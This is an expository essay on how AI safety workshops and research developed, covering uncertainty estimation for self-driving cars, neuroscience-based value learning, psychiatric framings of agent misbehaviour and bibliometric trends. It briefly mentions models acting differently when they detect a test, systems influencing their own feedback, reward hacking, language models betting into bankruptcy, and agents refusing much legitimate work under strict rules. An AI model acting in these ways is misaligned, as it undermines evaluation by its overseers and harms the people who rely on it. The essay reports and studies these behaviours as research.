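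Schwaiger and Roscher, two of the four authors, took up that last point at the next AISafety workshop, asking whether uncertainty estimates are enough to detect unfamiliar inputs. Espinoza, who had founded the workshops, co-wrote another comparison of uncertainty methods for vehicles in the same session, according to dblp. The ranking of methods may not carry over to other tasks. netidee's *Benchmarking framerate of uncertainty estimation methods for object detection* (2025) tested four uncertainty methods for locating objects in images on six data sets, and the simplest did best.

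### From an uncertain speed to a longer gap

The 2020 abstract *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* argued that researchers often justify uncertainty estimates by their use in safety but seldom explain the connection. Krzysztof Czarnecki and Rick Salay of the University of Waterloo had already been working on that connection. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019), originally a WAISE 2018 paper, proposed writing safety requirements for perception in terms of its uncertainty. For SafeAI 2020, Czarnecki and Salay worked with engineers at Intel on a way for the car to use uncertainty estimates while driving.

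They started from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules published in 2017 that guarantee no collisions if everybody follows them. One rule sets a minimum distance to the car in front. In a simplified form, without the allowance for the rear car speeding up before it reacts, it is

$$d_{\min} = v_r\,\rho + \frac{v_r^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's reaction time. The rear car brakes at a rate of at least $b_r$, and the front car at no more than $b_f$. The three terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, its braking distance, and the front car's braking distance.

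The rule assumes that these speeds are known exactly. *PURSS*, by Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, replaces each value with an interval that contains the true value with a chosen probability, and allows only actions that are safe for every value in the interval. In its example, the front car's estimated speed is 30 metres per second with a standard deviation of 1, so the interval is 29 to 31 at 68% confidence and 28 to 32 at 95%.

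Suppose the rear car also travels at 30 metres per second, reacts in one second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, while the front car could brake at 8. If the front car's speed is certain, the minimum gap is

$$30 + 90 - 56.25 = 63.75 \text{ metres}$$

It is dangerous if the front car is slower than it seems, because it will stop in a shorter distance. If its true speed is 29 metres per second, the required gap grows to about 67 metres, and at 28 it grows to 71. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of overestimating the speed by more than 6 metres per second is about one in a billion, and a gap of 84 metres guards against errors up to that size.

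The same idea works for object categories. If the system can't distinguish a parked trailer from a moving car ahead, it can report only "obstruction in lane", and the car then chooses an action that is safe for both. Some classification mistakes don't matter because the same actions are safe whichever answer is true.

This is a better use of uncertainty than a single threshold, since the car keeps slightly more distance when it is slightly unsure. But the method requires extremely good estimates. In the slides *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, Czarnecki derived example requirements for a car that follows the rules. The car has to tell whether something is blocking its lane, and how far away it is to within 5 centimetres, with a failure level of one in a billion. Distinguishing a vehicle from a static object needs a failure level of only one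 in ten thousand, for 90% of the time. Czarnecki concluded that nobody could assure machine learning to the level that collision avoidance requires, and that machine learning was more useful for reducing risks further ahead.

He also noted that RSS already makes cars more cautious than human drivers, for instance when merging. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* found that allowing for the worst case in road and vehicle conditions can restrict a car much further, and that in some situations RSS can't guarantee safety. Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022) continued work on the problem in *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, which extended RSS with a limit on the probability that a car keeps less than the true safety distance.

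### Listing the conditions and noticing a change

An uncertainty estimate holds only for the conditions in which it was checked, so engineers need to specify those conditions, which they call the operational design domain. Koopman and Fratrik found the usual descriptions too simple in their SafeAI 2019 paper, *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* American guidance listed road types, geography, speed, weather and "other domain constraints", and in their experience the last category contained a great many things. It includes blue stop signs, temporary traffic rules during a hurricane evacuation, funeral processions, and chairs people put out to reserve a parking space.

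Koopman and Fratrik sorted these items along four axes: the operating domain, objects and events, the car's own manoeuvres, and faults. Developers have to consider combinations, such as a lane change in icy rain with a dirty sensor. For each combination, they can either make sure the car handles it or declare it out of bounds, in which case the car has to detect when it is in that situation. Just 50 items on each axis would produce 6.25 million combinations. Koopman and Fratrik acknowledged that managing this number was still an open problem and that their lists were almost certainly incomplete. They also warned against dismissing a combination as unlikely, because unlikely events happen often across a large fleet.

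At WAISE 2018, Ashmore and Hill proposed a check on the data that can detect changes nobody thought to list in advance. It uses boxes, each of which sets a lower and an upper limit for every input measurement. If a box contained 2% of the training data but contains 20% of the inputs in service, the conditions have probably changed, even if no single input looks strange. The boxes are easy to inspect, but they become less informative when there are very many measurements, as in an image with a million pixels. Ashmore and Hill suggested compressing images to a few numbers first, but the check then depends on what the compression keeps.

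### Uncertainty wrappers

Kläs and Lena Sembach presented the uncertainty wrapper at WAISE 2019, and researchers at Fraunhofer IESE have developed it ever since. A wrapper treats the model as a black box. It uses a decision tree to sort situations by factors such as rain, darkness or a steamed-up lens, and each leaf of the tree groups situations with a similar error rate. For each leaf, the developers count the model's errors on fresh data and calculate an upper limit for the true error rate at a chosen confidence level. A domain expert can read the tree and object to it.

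If one end point has 200 test images and no errors, the standard limit at 99.9% confidence is

$$1 - 0.001^{1/200} \approx 3.4\%$$

Finding no errors in 200 images therefore supports only a modest claim about the error rate. By the same formula, showing that the rate is below one in a billion would require almost seven billion images without an error.

In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) extended the wrapper to series of images of the same traffic sign, taken as a car approaches it. They took 1,307 such series of German signs and added artificial rain, haze, dirt and other defects, in combinations that matched German weather records. Combining the classifications of up to ten successive images by vote reduced the average error rate from 7.89% to 5.57%.

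Multiplying the uncertainties, so that two images that each have a 10% chance of error give a combined 1%, turned out to be highly overconfident, because fog that causes one error will probably cause the next. Groß and colleagues instead gave the tree four facts about the series, including how many of the answers so far agree with the vote. For 65.9% of cases, the new wrapper could guarantee an uncertainty of at most 0.72%, with 99.9% confidence. The lowest uncertainty the older wrapper could guarantee was more than twice as high, and that guarantee covered about half as many cases.

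The experiment left out the third source of uncertainty because all the images were within scope by design. The standard limit also treats test images as independent, even though each original series appeared in 28 altered versions. Fraunhofer IESE has since worked on estimating uncertainty about scope from the statistical distance between new and old data, which is close to what Ashmore and Hill had in mind.

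*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) reports an earlier comparison in which uncertainty wrappers had advantages over deep ensembles when training data were scarce. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) applied uncertainty wrappers to flow cytometry, a laboratory technique for examining cells, in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*. This research direction has continued with the same method and largely the same people.

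### What the standards took over

Three later standards address many of the same problems. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that occur without any part failing, for example when low sun blinds a camera. Typical causes are poor data quality and use outside the intended scope. Despite this overlap, the workshops are very unlikely to be the source of the standard's main idea, because ISO published a preliminary version in January 2019, when WAISE had been held only once. The full standard followed in 2022.

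The earlier work most clearly influenced UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that first appeared in 2020. Koopman led the drafting, and dblp lists a WAISE 2019 paper in which he, Fratrik and two colleagues presented their approach to such a standard. UL 4600 requires a safety case and contains long lists of topics the case must address. Koopman and Fratrik had wanted their own lists to start a public master list for this purpose.

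ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, is specifically about AI in road vehicles. Simon Burton, who led the work on it, had written a WAISE 2019 paper with Habli and Hawkins about confidence in the evidence for machine learning. It covers requirements for data, assurance arguments and monitoring after release. ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't require any of the workshop methods, so a company can follow it without using a wrapper, an ensemble or RSS.

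There is much less evidence of use in products. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) states that adoption in safety-critical applications "remains limited", though it relies on a 2023 survey. The reason it gives is that the true uncertainty is often unknown, so developers can't easily check an estimate. No known public document from 2025 or 2026 shows an uncertainty wrapper or the Waterloo distance rule in a car on sale. However, carmakers publish little about their perception software, so they may use similar methods without saying so.

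### Language models and the missing domain

Alignment researchers have also worked on calibration, apparently without using the engineers' papers. Hendrycks and colleagues included it in their 2021 agenda but cited none of these 17 papers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models could often estimate whether their own answers were correct. A year later, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated before the last stage of its training and much less so afterwards. Both results concern the model's own probabilities, which Kläs had advised against relying on.

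Slides by Fraunhofer IKS (2022) borrow the terms "distributional shift" and "scalable oversight" from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al.) to describe the difficulty of handling rare events and changing surroundings. In that paper, scalable oversight instead refers to the problem of supervising a system when checking its work takes a lot of resources.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) is closer to the engineers' way of thinking. It argues that an agent should stop or ask for help when the expected benefit of intervening outweighs the drawbacks, whatever the uncertainty score. An estimate that controls irreversible actions has to be much better than one that is only logged. This resembles the distance rule, where the amount of uncertainty matters only through its effect on what is safe to do.

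The paper's experiment used 300 attempts by an agent to answer questions that require several facts. Labelled examples improved the calibration of the confidence estimates but didn't make them better at telling good attempts from bad ones. An estimate based only on the step number had an AUROC of about 0.56, barely better than guessing. The best signal was a running product of the confidence in each step, which needed no labelled examples. For instance, ten steps at 95% each give about 60%. This suggests that the engineers' recalibration also works for language models but that their way of sorting situations may not. Rain and darkness separate easy images from hard ones, but nobody has found an equally simple list of conditions for questions.

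The larger difficulty is that a wrapper's guarantee applies only to a defined population, such as German signs seen from a car, and developers need a representative sample of that population. People ask a general chatbot about almost anything, their habits change, and some of them search for inputs that make it fail. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test would also make the sample unrepresentative. The guarantee therefore fails for a general chatbot, although a confidence score may still help to decide which answers to check first.

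Engineers would reply that a car's environment isn't fixed either. Signs change and drivers develop new habits, so engineers restrict the domain in which the car operates, watch for departures from it and revise the safety argument. Khlaaf's proposal to define operating conditions for general-purpose AI follows the same reasoning. A hospital that used a language model only to sort referral letters by department could test it on a few thousand past letters, count the errors separately for scanned and typed letters, and send anything unusual to a clerk. The model's developer couldn't do this for the hospital because it doesn't have the letters. This reasoning is less convincing for an agent that chooses its own tools and websites. Under Koopman and Fratrik's rule, the agent would have to stop whenever it met a combination that nobody had validated, so it would refuse much of the work people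 want a general agent to do.

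## Human values from neuroscience and psychology

Two adjacent papers in the WAISE 2018 volume drew on the sciences of the mind rather than engineering. One sought an account of what people value, and the other sought a way to classify and treat AI misbehaviour. Each led to a second paper by its same three authors at SafeAI 2019.

### A head start in learning values

In *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), Gopal Sarma of Emory University, Nick Hay of the company Vicarious and Adam Safron of Northwestern University started from Russell's view that machines will have to infer human values from what people do. They added that what a machine assumes before it observes any behavior also matters. With more accurate assumptions it needs fewer examples, so a machine that acts while it learns has fewer chances to do harm.

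They gave no numbers, but a simple case illustrates the argument. Suppose a household robot is choosing between two hypotheses about its owner's values, and everything it observes is three times as likely under the correct one. After $n$ observations, the odds on the correct hypothesis are

$$\text{odds}_n = \text{odds}_0 \times 3^n$$

To be 99% sure, the robot needs odds of 99 to 1. It needs five observations to get there if it starts with even odds, three if it starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the correct hypothesis, and seven if it starts with odds of 9 to 1 against. Brain science therefore helps only if it favours the correct hypothesis.

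The starting assumptions were to come largely from affective neuroscience, which studies how brains produce emotions. Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, suggested dividing human values into three layers:

- reward systems that all mammals share, namely play, panic or grief, fear, rage, seeking, lust and care;
- human elaborations of these, such as family membership, storytelling and gift giving;
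- the results of thousands of years of human thought and culture.

The argument depends on two premises: that human values grow out of emotions, which Sarma and colleagues called only a possibility, and that people share the underlying brain systems with other mammals. Even if both are true, knowing which brain systems people have leaves much about their values unknown. The existence of a system for care, for example, doesn't determine whether a robot's owner would rather have help or privacy. Neuroscience also has least to offer on the cultural layer of values, where people probably disagree most.

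A similar proposal, *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (2019), recommended using scientific knowledge of moral judgement to write down an AI system's values, instead of having it learn people's intuitions.

### Replications and simulated animals

Sarma and colleagues knew that the science might be unreliable, because large projects had recently failed to reproduce many published findings in psychology. They called for an organised effort to identify and repeat the studies on which a theory of human values would depend most. They also wanted experts to resolve the most important disputes, such as whether emotions come from evolved brain programs or whether people mostly construct them through social inference. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues for the second view, which would remove much of the basis for the mammalian layer if it is right.

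They suggested choosing the studies with the Delphi method, in which experts give their opinions over several rounds and move towards a consensus. By the time of the SafeAI paper, Sarma and colleagues had opened a project on the Open Science Framework, a site for sharing research, and were collecting suggestions there.

The SafeAI paper also proposed simulating the nervous systems of simple animals, along with their bodies and surroundings, as a test bed. Researchers would start with a nematode worm (302 neurons), a fruit fly (about 100,000) and a zebrafish (about 10 million), and could then adapt DeepMind's gridworld tests to these animals. They might find, for example, that some species are more prone to addiction than others, and then alter a simulated brain to make it less prone. Sarma and colleagues had "no illusions" about the difficulty. A simulated worm would be much easier to inspect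 than a person, but researchers would learn more from it about how to build a stable agent than about what people value.

### Misbehaviour as a disorder

In the neighbouring paper, *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI* (2018), Vahid Behzadan and Arslan Munir of Kansas State University and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville argued that AI systems were becoming too complex for engineers to work out mathematically which states they could reach. Human brains are also too complex for that, yet psychiatrists diagnose and treat their disorders.

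The paper called for research on modelling, diagnosing and treating disorders in learning agents. Researchers would build mathematical models and simulations of disorders such as addiction and anxiety. For diagnosis, they would detect statistically unusual behaviour and classify it with a catalogue like the *DSM*, the American Psychiatric Association's manual. For treatment, they would retrain the agent in controlled surroundings, as in behavioural therapy, or manipulate its reward signal from outside, much as some drugs act on dopamine in the brain. Treatment would be useful where resetting an agent would destroy valuable skills. Behzadan and colleagues warned that simply deleting harmful experiences from an agent's memory could make its behaviour worse.

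Their definition of a disorder covered any behaviour that harms the agent, its environment or society, which is broad enough to include the whole alignment problem. It would apply to a warehouse robot that throws parcels because its reward favours throwing, even though the robot has learned exactly what it was trained to do. Diagnosing the robot with a disorder would draw attention away from the reward, where the fault lies.

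### Addiction in the game of Snake

The SafeAI 2019 experiment built on a 2004 model of addiction by the neuroscientist A. David Redish. In this model, the brain learns the value $V$ of each state from its prediction error,

$$\delta = \gamma\,[R(s_{t+1}) + V(s_{t+1})] - V(s_t)$$

where $R$ is the reward. Normally $V(s_t)$ rises until $\delta$ is 0 and learning stops. Cocaine causes a surge of dopamine that acts like a positive error however high $V$ already is, so the value of the states that lead to the drug keeps rising.

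Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, looked for something similar in a Q-learning agent that plays Snake. The player steers a snake around a grid. It grows by one cell for each seed it eats and dies if it hits a wall or itself. The researchers added a "drug" that brings $k$ times the reward of a seed but lengthens the snake by $u$ cells, which makes survival harder. They derived two conditions for addiction on a grid of $n \times n$ cells with a snake of initial length $L_0$:

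$$\frac{k-1}{\gamma} > n^2 - L_0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{k}{u} < 1$$

The grid had 64 cells and the snake started with four, so the left side of the first condition had to exceed 60. The discount factor was 0.9, and a seed was worth 20 points.

| Run | Points per drug | Cells added per drug | $(k-1)/\gamma$ | $k/u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug without effect | 0 | 0 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
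| Weak drug | 30 | 4 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Strong drug | 120 | 8 | 5.56 | 0.75 |

With either the weak or the strong drug, the agents scored lower than those in the first run and ate slightly more drugs than seeds. Behzadan and colleagues concluded that such agents can develop addictive behaviour.

The evidence for this is weak. They acknowledged that the difference between drugs and seeds eaten was not significant and that the agents might have got stuck in a mediocre strategy. They also wrote that the strong drug met both conditions, but it misses the first by a factor of more than ten. To meet it, $k$ would have to exceed 55. Since $u$ must be larger than $k$, a single drug would then make the snake fill at least 60 of the 64 cells. Addiction could still occur because the first condition is sufficient rather than necessary, but the experiment didn't test the theory.

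The drug in Snake also works differently from cocaine in Redish's model. It gives an ordinary reward that the agent can learn to predict, so the drug's value doesn't keep rising. The lower scores may simply reflect a harder game and unfinished training.

### Learning from human ratings

Developers found a way to train acceptable behaviour without a theory of values. *Bioalignment* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Paul Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017, as one of the two dominant approaches to alignment. Sarma and colleagues had cited Christiano's paper at SafeAI 2019. For a language model, the method usually works as follows:

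1. The model gives two answers, A and B, to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict such choices. It gives each answer a score $r$ and assumes that people prefer A with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the first model to give answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

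If raters prefer A 60% of the time, the best-fitting difference between the scores is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Nobody has to explain why A is better or whether the preference comes from care, fear or culture. Raters only have to recognise the better answer, so developers could start at once, while the replication project would first have had to settle long disputes about emotion. Constitutional AI, the other dominant approach, doesn't need a theory of the brain either. It replaces many of the human ratings with a model's own judgements, based on written principles.

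The score of 0.41 is the same whether everyone slightly prefers A or 60% of people always want A and 40% always want B. In the second case, training for the highest score pushes the model towards giving everyone A. The ratings don't determine whose preferences should count or how to weigh them. They also record what people approve of at the time, which may not be what they would want after seeing the consequences. A system may also be able to influence the feedback it receives. In situations unlike any the raters have seen, the outcome depends on how the model happens to generalise.

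Human ratings therefore solved an easier problem than the one Sarma and colleagues had posed. That is a good reason for a company to use ratings in a product, but ratings don't explain what people value and why.

### The 2024 roadmap

Neuroscientists returned to that question five years later. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) reviews ways brain research could make AI safer, including work on the brain's reward functions. It cites the two workshop papers by Sarma, Hay and Safron, and the earlier *Mammalian Value Systems*. Its discussion of the proposal mentions no results from the replication project, and it is unclear whether Sarma, Hay and Safron took that project further.

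Under the roadmap, developers would copy useful human drives but leave out aggression and power-seeking. One candidate is homeostasis, in which a reward shrinks as a need is met. Water, for example, is less rewarding to someone who is no longer thirsty. Mineault and colleagues apply this to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the whole world into paper clips. With homeostatic drives, each further paper clip would bring the AI less reward. However, an agent with no better option would keep going for even a small reward, so the drive would have to reach zero or turn negative. The roadmap notes that not all human drives do this. The reward from food never quite disappears, which some researchers blame for obesity.

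Human rewards are hard to identify because they have many components and change with age and circumstances. Comparing artificial networks with brain recordings hasn't revealed what the brain optimises. Vision models' scores for similarity to the brain barely changed in six years, and a language model trained to predict the next word matches brain recordings no better than one trained to translate into English. Songbirds are the best-understood case of a learned value. A young bird memorises its tutor's song, and its dopamine neurons fire more when its own attempt sounds better than expected.

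The roadmap also covers a proposal by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, which it says overlaps substantially with the 2019 workshop paper. Byrnes estimates that 96% of the brain learns from scratch, and that the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains the innate drives that steer this learning. He wants researchers to work out the drives behind human social and moral instincts, edit them and build them into AGI.

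Simulations of animals have also advanced, mostly for biology research. One team used simplified neurons to simulate a whole fly brain from its wiring diagram, and reproduced feeding and grooming. More detailed models need far more computation, about 500 hours on a single processor core to simulate one second of activity in 30,000 to 50,000 neurons. The fly simulation is also still far from being a test for reward hacking.

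### Brain data in 2026

This is a partial revival, mostly in the form of proposals. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, a co-author of the roadmap, suggests learning from the social instincts that allowed people to domesticate animals. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes training reward models to predict brain signals as well as ratings. This would add information about the raters' reactions without settling whose reactions should count.

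*Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026) tests learning agents that lose reward when their choices leave a partner worse off. The weight of this penalty, 1.118, comes from human data. These agents chose the safe option more often than agents with a weight of 1, and their choices were closer to people's. But the estimate behind the weight was far from statistically significant ($p = 0.44$), and it was based on how happy people felt, not on the available brain images. Sarma and colleagues wanted to check shaky findings like this before anyone built them into an AI system. Matching people's behavior also didn't maximize welfare, which would have been highest with a penalty of zero.

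### Psychiatric terms for language models

Psychiatric language has become more common since chatbots spread. *Towards Healthy AI* (2023), which argues that language models need therapists too, cites the WAISE psychopathology paper, as Behzadan and colleagues' own Snake paper had. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) catalogues neurotic behaviour in learning robots and proposes a form of psychoanalysis for them. *M-CARE* (2026) comes closest to the catalogue Behzadan and colleagues wanted. It describes 20 cases and classifies them by cause rather than symptom, because the cause determines the remedy. A problem caused by the instructions may need a new prompt, while one in the model itself may need retraining.

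It is unclear whether any of the newer work derives from the 2018 paper. Psychiatry is an obvious source of terms for odd behaviour in a system that talks, and Behzadan and colleagues cited earlier papers with the same idea. Some recent research also has a different aim. *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025), for example, suggests using AI systems as models of human illness to speed up psychiatric research.

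Developers have also tried clinical interviews. According to Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026), Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 20 hours of psychiatry. But a model's reports about itself are hard to interpret. When Anthropic asked the model 25 times whether it endorsed the written principles behind its training, it agreed every time, but always added that this training might have produced its answer.

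Behavioural experiments give firmer evidence. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six language models play a slot machine that paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so each bet lost 10% on average. The models started with $100 and could stop at any time. With a fixed bet of $10, no model went bankrupt in more than 3.1% of games. When the models could choose bets between $5 and $100, their bankruptcy rates ranged from 5% to 72%.

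A further experiment on one model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, traced the bankruptcies to the freedom to change stakes between rounds. The model went bankrupt in 5% of games when it had to keep its first stake, of up to $70, and in 85% when it could choose a new stake each round under the same limit. Lee and colleagues call this behaviour "addiction-like" but do not claim that the models feel any craving.

This is a better test than Snake because the best choice is clear. If the odds are known and the goal is the highest expected balance, the model should stop at once. All six models are small or several generations old, so the rates may not apply to current ones. But the study identifies a condition that developers can change without first deciding whether the model has a disorder. For example, they could require a person's approval before an agent that handles money raises its stake after a loss.

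## Why research effort moved across the whole field

Research on side-effect penalties slowed in the same few years that human ratings became the usual way to train chatbots, and the joint workshops began to shrink soon afterwards. Changes this close together probably share some causes unrelated to whether any one method worked.

### The arrival of language models

The workshops' records show fairly closely when the main change happened. *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)* (Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2021) shows that SafeAI still had two papers and an invited talk on side effects in February 2021. *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023) lists 28 accepted papers from two years later. None had language models in its title, because manuscripts were due on 11 November 2022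 and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until 30 November.

The organisers of the sister workshop took another year to react. Their call for AISafety 2023, with a deadline in May, still listed side effects, interruptibility and reward hacking, and didn't mention language models. The AISafety 2024 call named generative AI and large language models in its opening lines and warned of "harmful or untruthful responses". The companies that build the models had moved earlier. In early 2022, OpenAI described language models trained on human feedback to follow instructions, and the same year Anthropic published a study of whether models can predict which questions they will answer correctly.

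The change affected many research directions at once because they shared assumptions about the agent. Both side-effect penalties and Riedl and Harrison's simulation were meant for an agent that learns a task from rewards it receives as it works. A chatbot learns a great deal from text before anyone rewards it, and its weights usually stay fixed while people use it. Researchers who wanted to keep an old method had to adapt it first, as Overman and Bayati did in 2026. A newcomer could probably get a result sooner by testing an existing model.

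### Growth at the large conferences

In 2026, a small team used a language model to read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conferences, had accepted since 2019. It classified 2,328 of them as AI safety and sorted these into 17 subfields.

| Conference year | Share classified as safety | Number classified as safety | All papers accepted |
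|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The share grew about 25-fold from 2019, but only nine papers were counted that year. If the language model missed another nine, the true growth is half as large. Measured from 2020, the growth is about 12-fold. The share nearly tripled from 2023 to 2024. This increase depends much less on a few doubtful cases, and its timing matches the date from the workshop calls.

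The largest subfield also changed in 2023, when interpretability, the study of how models work inside, overtook adversarial robustness. Over the whole period, there were 657 papers on interpretability, 457 on training methods for alignment, and 27 on agent foundations, the theory of idealised agents. The team didn't record what kind of system each paper studied, so these figures are only indirect evidence of a move to language models.

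The classification's separate category for reliability and explainability is a bigger problem for comparing the two communities. A paper on uncertainty in a car's camera system would probably fall there and not count as safety. The data left out the engineers' own conferences. It also left out workshops, preprints and forum posts, where much alignment research appears. The 25-fold growth therefore describes only part of the field, mostly the alignment community's.

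Growth looks slower under a much wider definition of AI safety research. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from ETO, a research observatory at Georgetown University, estimates that about 45,000 articles related to AI safety appeared between 2018 and 2023. ETO trained a model to identify them and warns that it produces some false positives. Annual output grew by 312%, or just over fourfold, but remained at about 2% of all AI research. Safety papers at the three conferences grew elevenfold from 2019 to 2023. ETO's count rose especially sharply in 2023, a year before the jump at the conferences. ETO's data include preprints, so part of that one-year gap may be the delay between writing a paper and presenting it.

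CSET, the Georgetown centre to which ETO belongs, had earlier grouped publications by their citations rather than by how authors describe their work, then looked for clusters on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Its definition of robustness includes poisoned training data and systems used in unfamiliar conditions, which are the subjects of activation clustering and much of the engineers' work on monitoring. Under this definition, the field of 2019 would look larger and its later growth smaller. However, CSET and ETO draw on the same collection of literature, so they aren't independent checks.

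The conference figures also help explain why alignment researchers needed the workshops less. In 2019, the three workshops published 56 papers, compared with nine safety papers at the three big conferences. Some of the 56 wouldn't have met the 2026 team's definition, but the difference is still large. Other workshops offered authors little formal publication. SafeML, the ICLR workshop of May 2019, published no proceedings and let authors submit the same paper elsewhere.

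By 2024, the main conferences were publishing hundreds of safety papers a year, and a paper there usually helps a researcher's career more than a workshop paper does. AAAI, which had hosted SafeAI, later included a special track on AI alignment in its main programme. The first paper in that track in the 2026 proceedings is about language models.

### What became of the workshops

SafeAI ended without any sign of declining interest. *The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence 2020 Workshop Program* (Bang, Barash and colleagues, 2020) gives submission figures for 2020, and *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives those for the last known edition of AISafety.

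| Edition | Submissions | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SafeAI 2020 | 45 | 13 full papers, 2 talks, 15 posters |
| SafeAI 2021 | 44 | 13 full papers, 1 talk, 11 posters |
| SafeAI 2023 | 48 | 17 full papers, 11 posters |
| AISafety 2024 | 11 | 8 full papers |

The fifth SafeAI workshop, in 2023, is the last known one, and the series website still presents it as current. AAAI kept hosting workshops on related subjects. The Interactive AI Magazine list for 2025 includes one on data sets and evaluators of AI safety and another on preparing for a world with superintelligence.

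AISafety shrank before it disappeared. In 2023 it shared a programme with a workshop on safe reinforcement learning, though each committee reviewed its own submissions. The organisers explained in Safe RL's *AI Safety – Safe RL Joint Workshop* that both committees expected the combination to be more compelling. The joint proceedings, dblp's *AISafety/SafeRL@IJCAI 2023*, contain nine papers, compared with 21 from AISafety alone in 2019. The AISafety organisers required authors to travel to Macao to present, which may have kept some away, but numbers were no better in South Korea the following year.

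IJCAI's official 2025 workshop list has 36 entries, six of which have language models or generative AI in their titles. AISafety is not on that list or the 2026 one, although the 2026 list includes new workshops on the safety of AI agents, generated content and robots. There is no known announcement that either series has closed, so the organisers' reasons are unknown.

WAISE has continued every year at SAFECOMP, the engineers' conference, and its ninth edition is scheduled for 22 September 2026 in Valencia. SAIAD, a workshop that SafeAI used to list as related, has also survived and widened its scope from cars to robots, aircraft, medicine and trains, according to its *old workshops* page. The subjects engineers study are also changing. SAFECOMP's *DAIES Workshop Tentative Program* for 2026 lists a paper by Feakins, Habli and two colleagues on whether language models are safe enough to use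 in cars.

### Which community left

dblp lists 21 papers by 60 authors for AISafety 2019 and eight papers by 32 authors for 2024. Alois Knoll, whose group works on automated driving, is the only person on both lists. The alignment researchers of 2019, including Krakovna, Everitt, Turner and Hadfield-Menell, had no papers there in 2024. Most of the 2024 papers dealt with robustness, privacy or hardware faults, and two involved language models. None of the eight was about side effects, off switches or human values.

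The York engineers had also stopped contributing papers to AISafety, but some still helped run it, which the author lists don't show. In 2024 McDermid was one of the ten organisers, and three of his York colleagues reviewed submissions. The main talks that year were about certifying AI in aircraft and a French industrial research programme. Krakovna and Russell, who had reviewed for SafeAI in 2021, were not on AISafety's 2024 committee. Brent Harrison, who co-invented the simulation method for interruptible agents, was one of the few people with an interest in alignment who still reviewed.

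Most of this shift happened late. Researchers from both sides were still on the same programme at SafeAI in February 2023. Russell had a paper on learning rewards from several teachers and spoke on a panel about AGI and alignment, Hadfield-Menell had a paper on attacks against learning agents, and the York group had one on assurance.

Alignment researchers had meanwhile started their own meetings. FAR.AI's *Past Events* describes the nonprofit's Alignment Workshop series, whose stated subject is the risks of AGI. It has been held in cities including New Orleans, Vienna and Singapore, and most recently in Seoul in July 2026. The older idea has not quite disappeared, since the organisers of AI-SS, a 2026 workshop for a European conference on dependable computing, again want to "bridge the dependability and AI research communities".

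### Money and jobs

The 2026 team also searched the safety papers for the names of funders and safety organisations. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers. The next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in ten. The fellowship programme MATS led the most papers, 48. Google DeepMind employed at least one author on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. A young alignment researcher's most likely employers were therefore companies that make language models, which gave the researcher access to those models and a reason to study them.

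This money can't directly explain most of the growth. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a known link to a safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the team could retrieve had one, or 16%. The team estimates that it missed about a tenth of such links, which wouldn't change the share much. Most new authors were apparently machine learning researchers who took up safety without money from the field's usual funders. Citations gave them an incentive to do so. ETO found that the average safety article had 28, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. Funders may still have influenced these newcomers indirectly, by paying for the early work that made the subject respectable.

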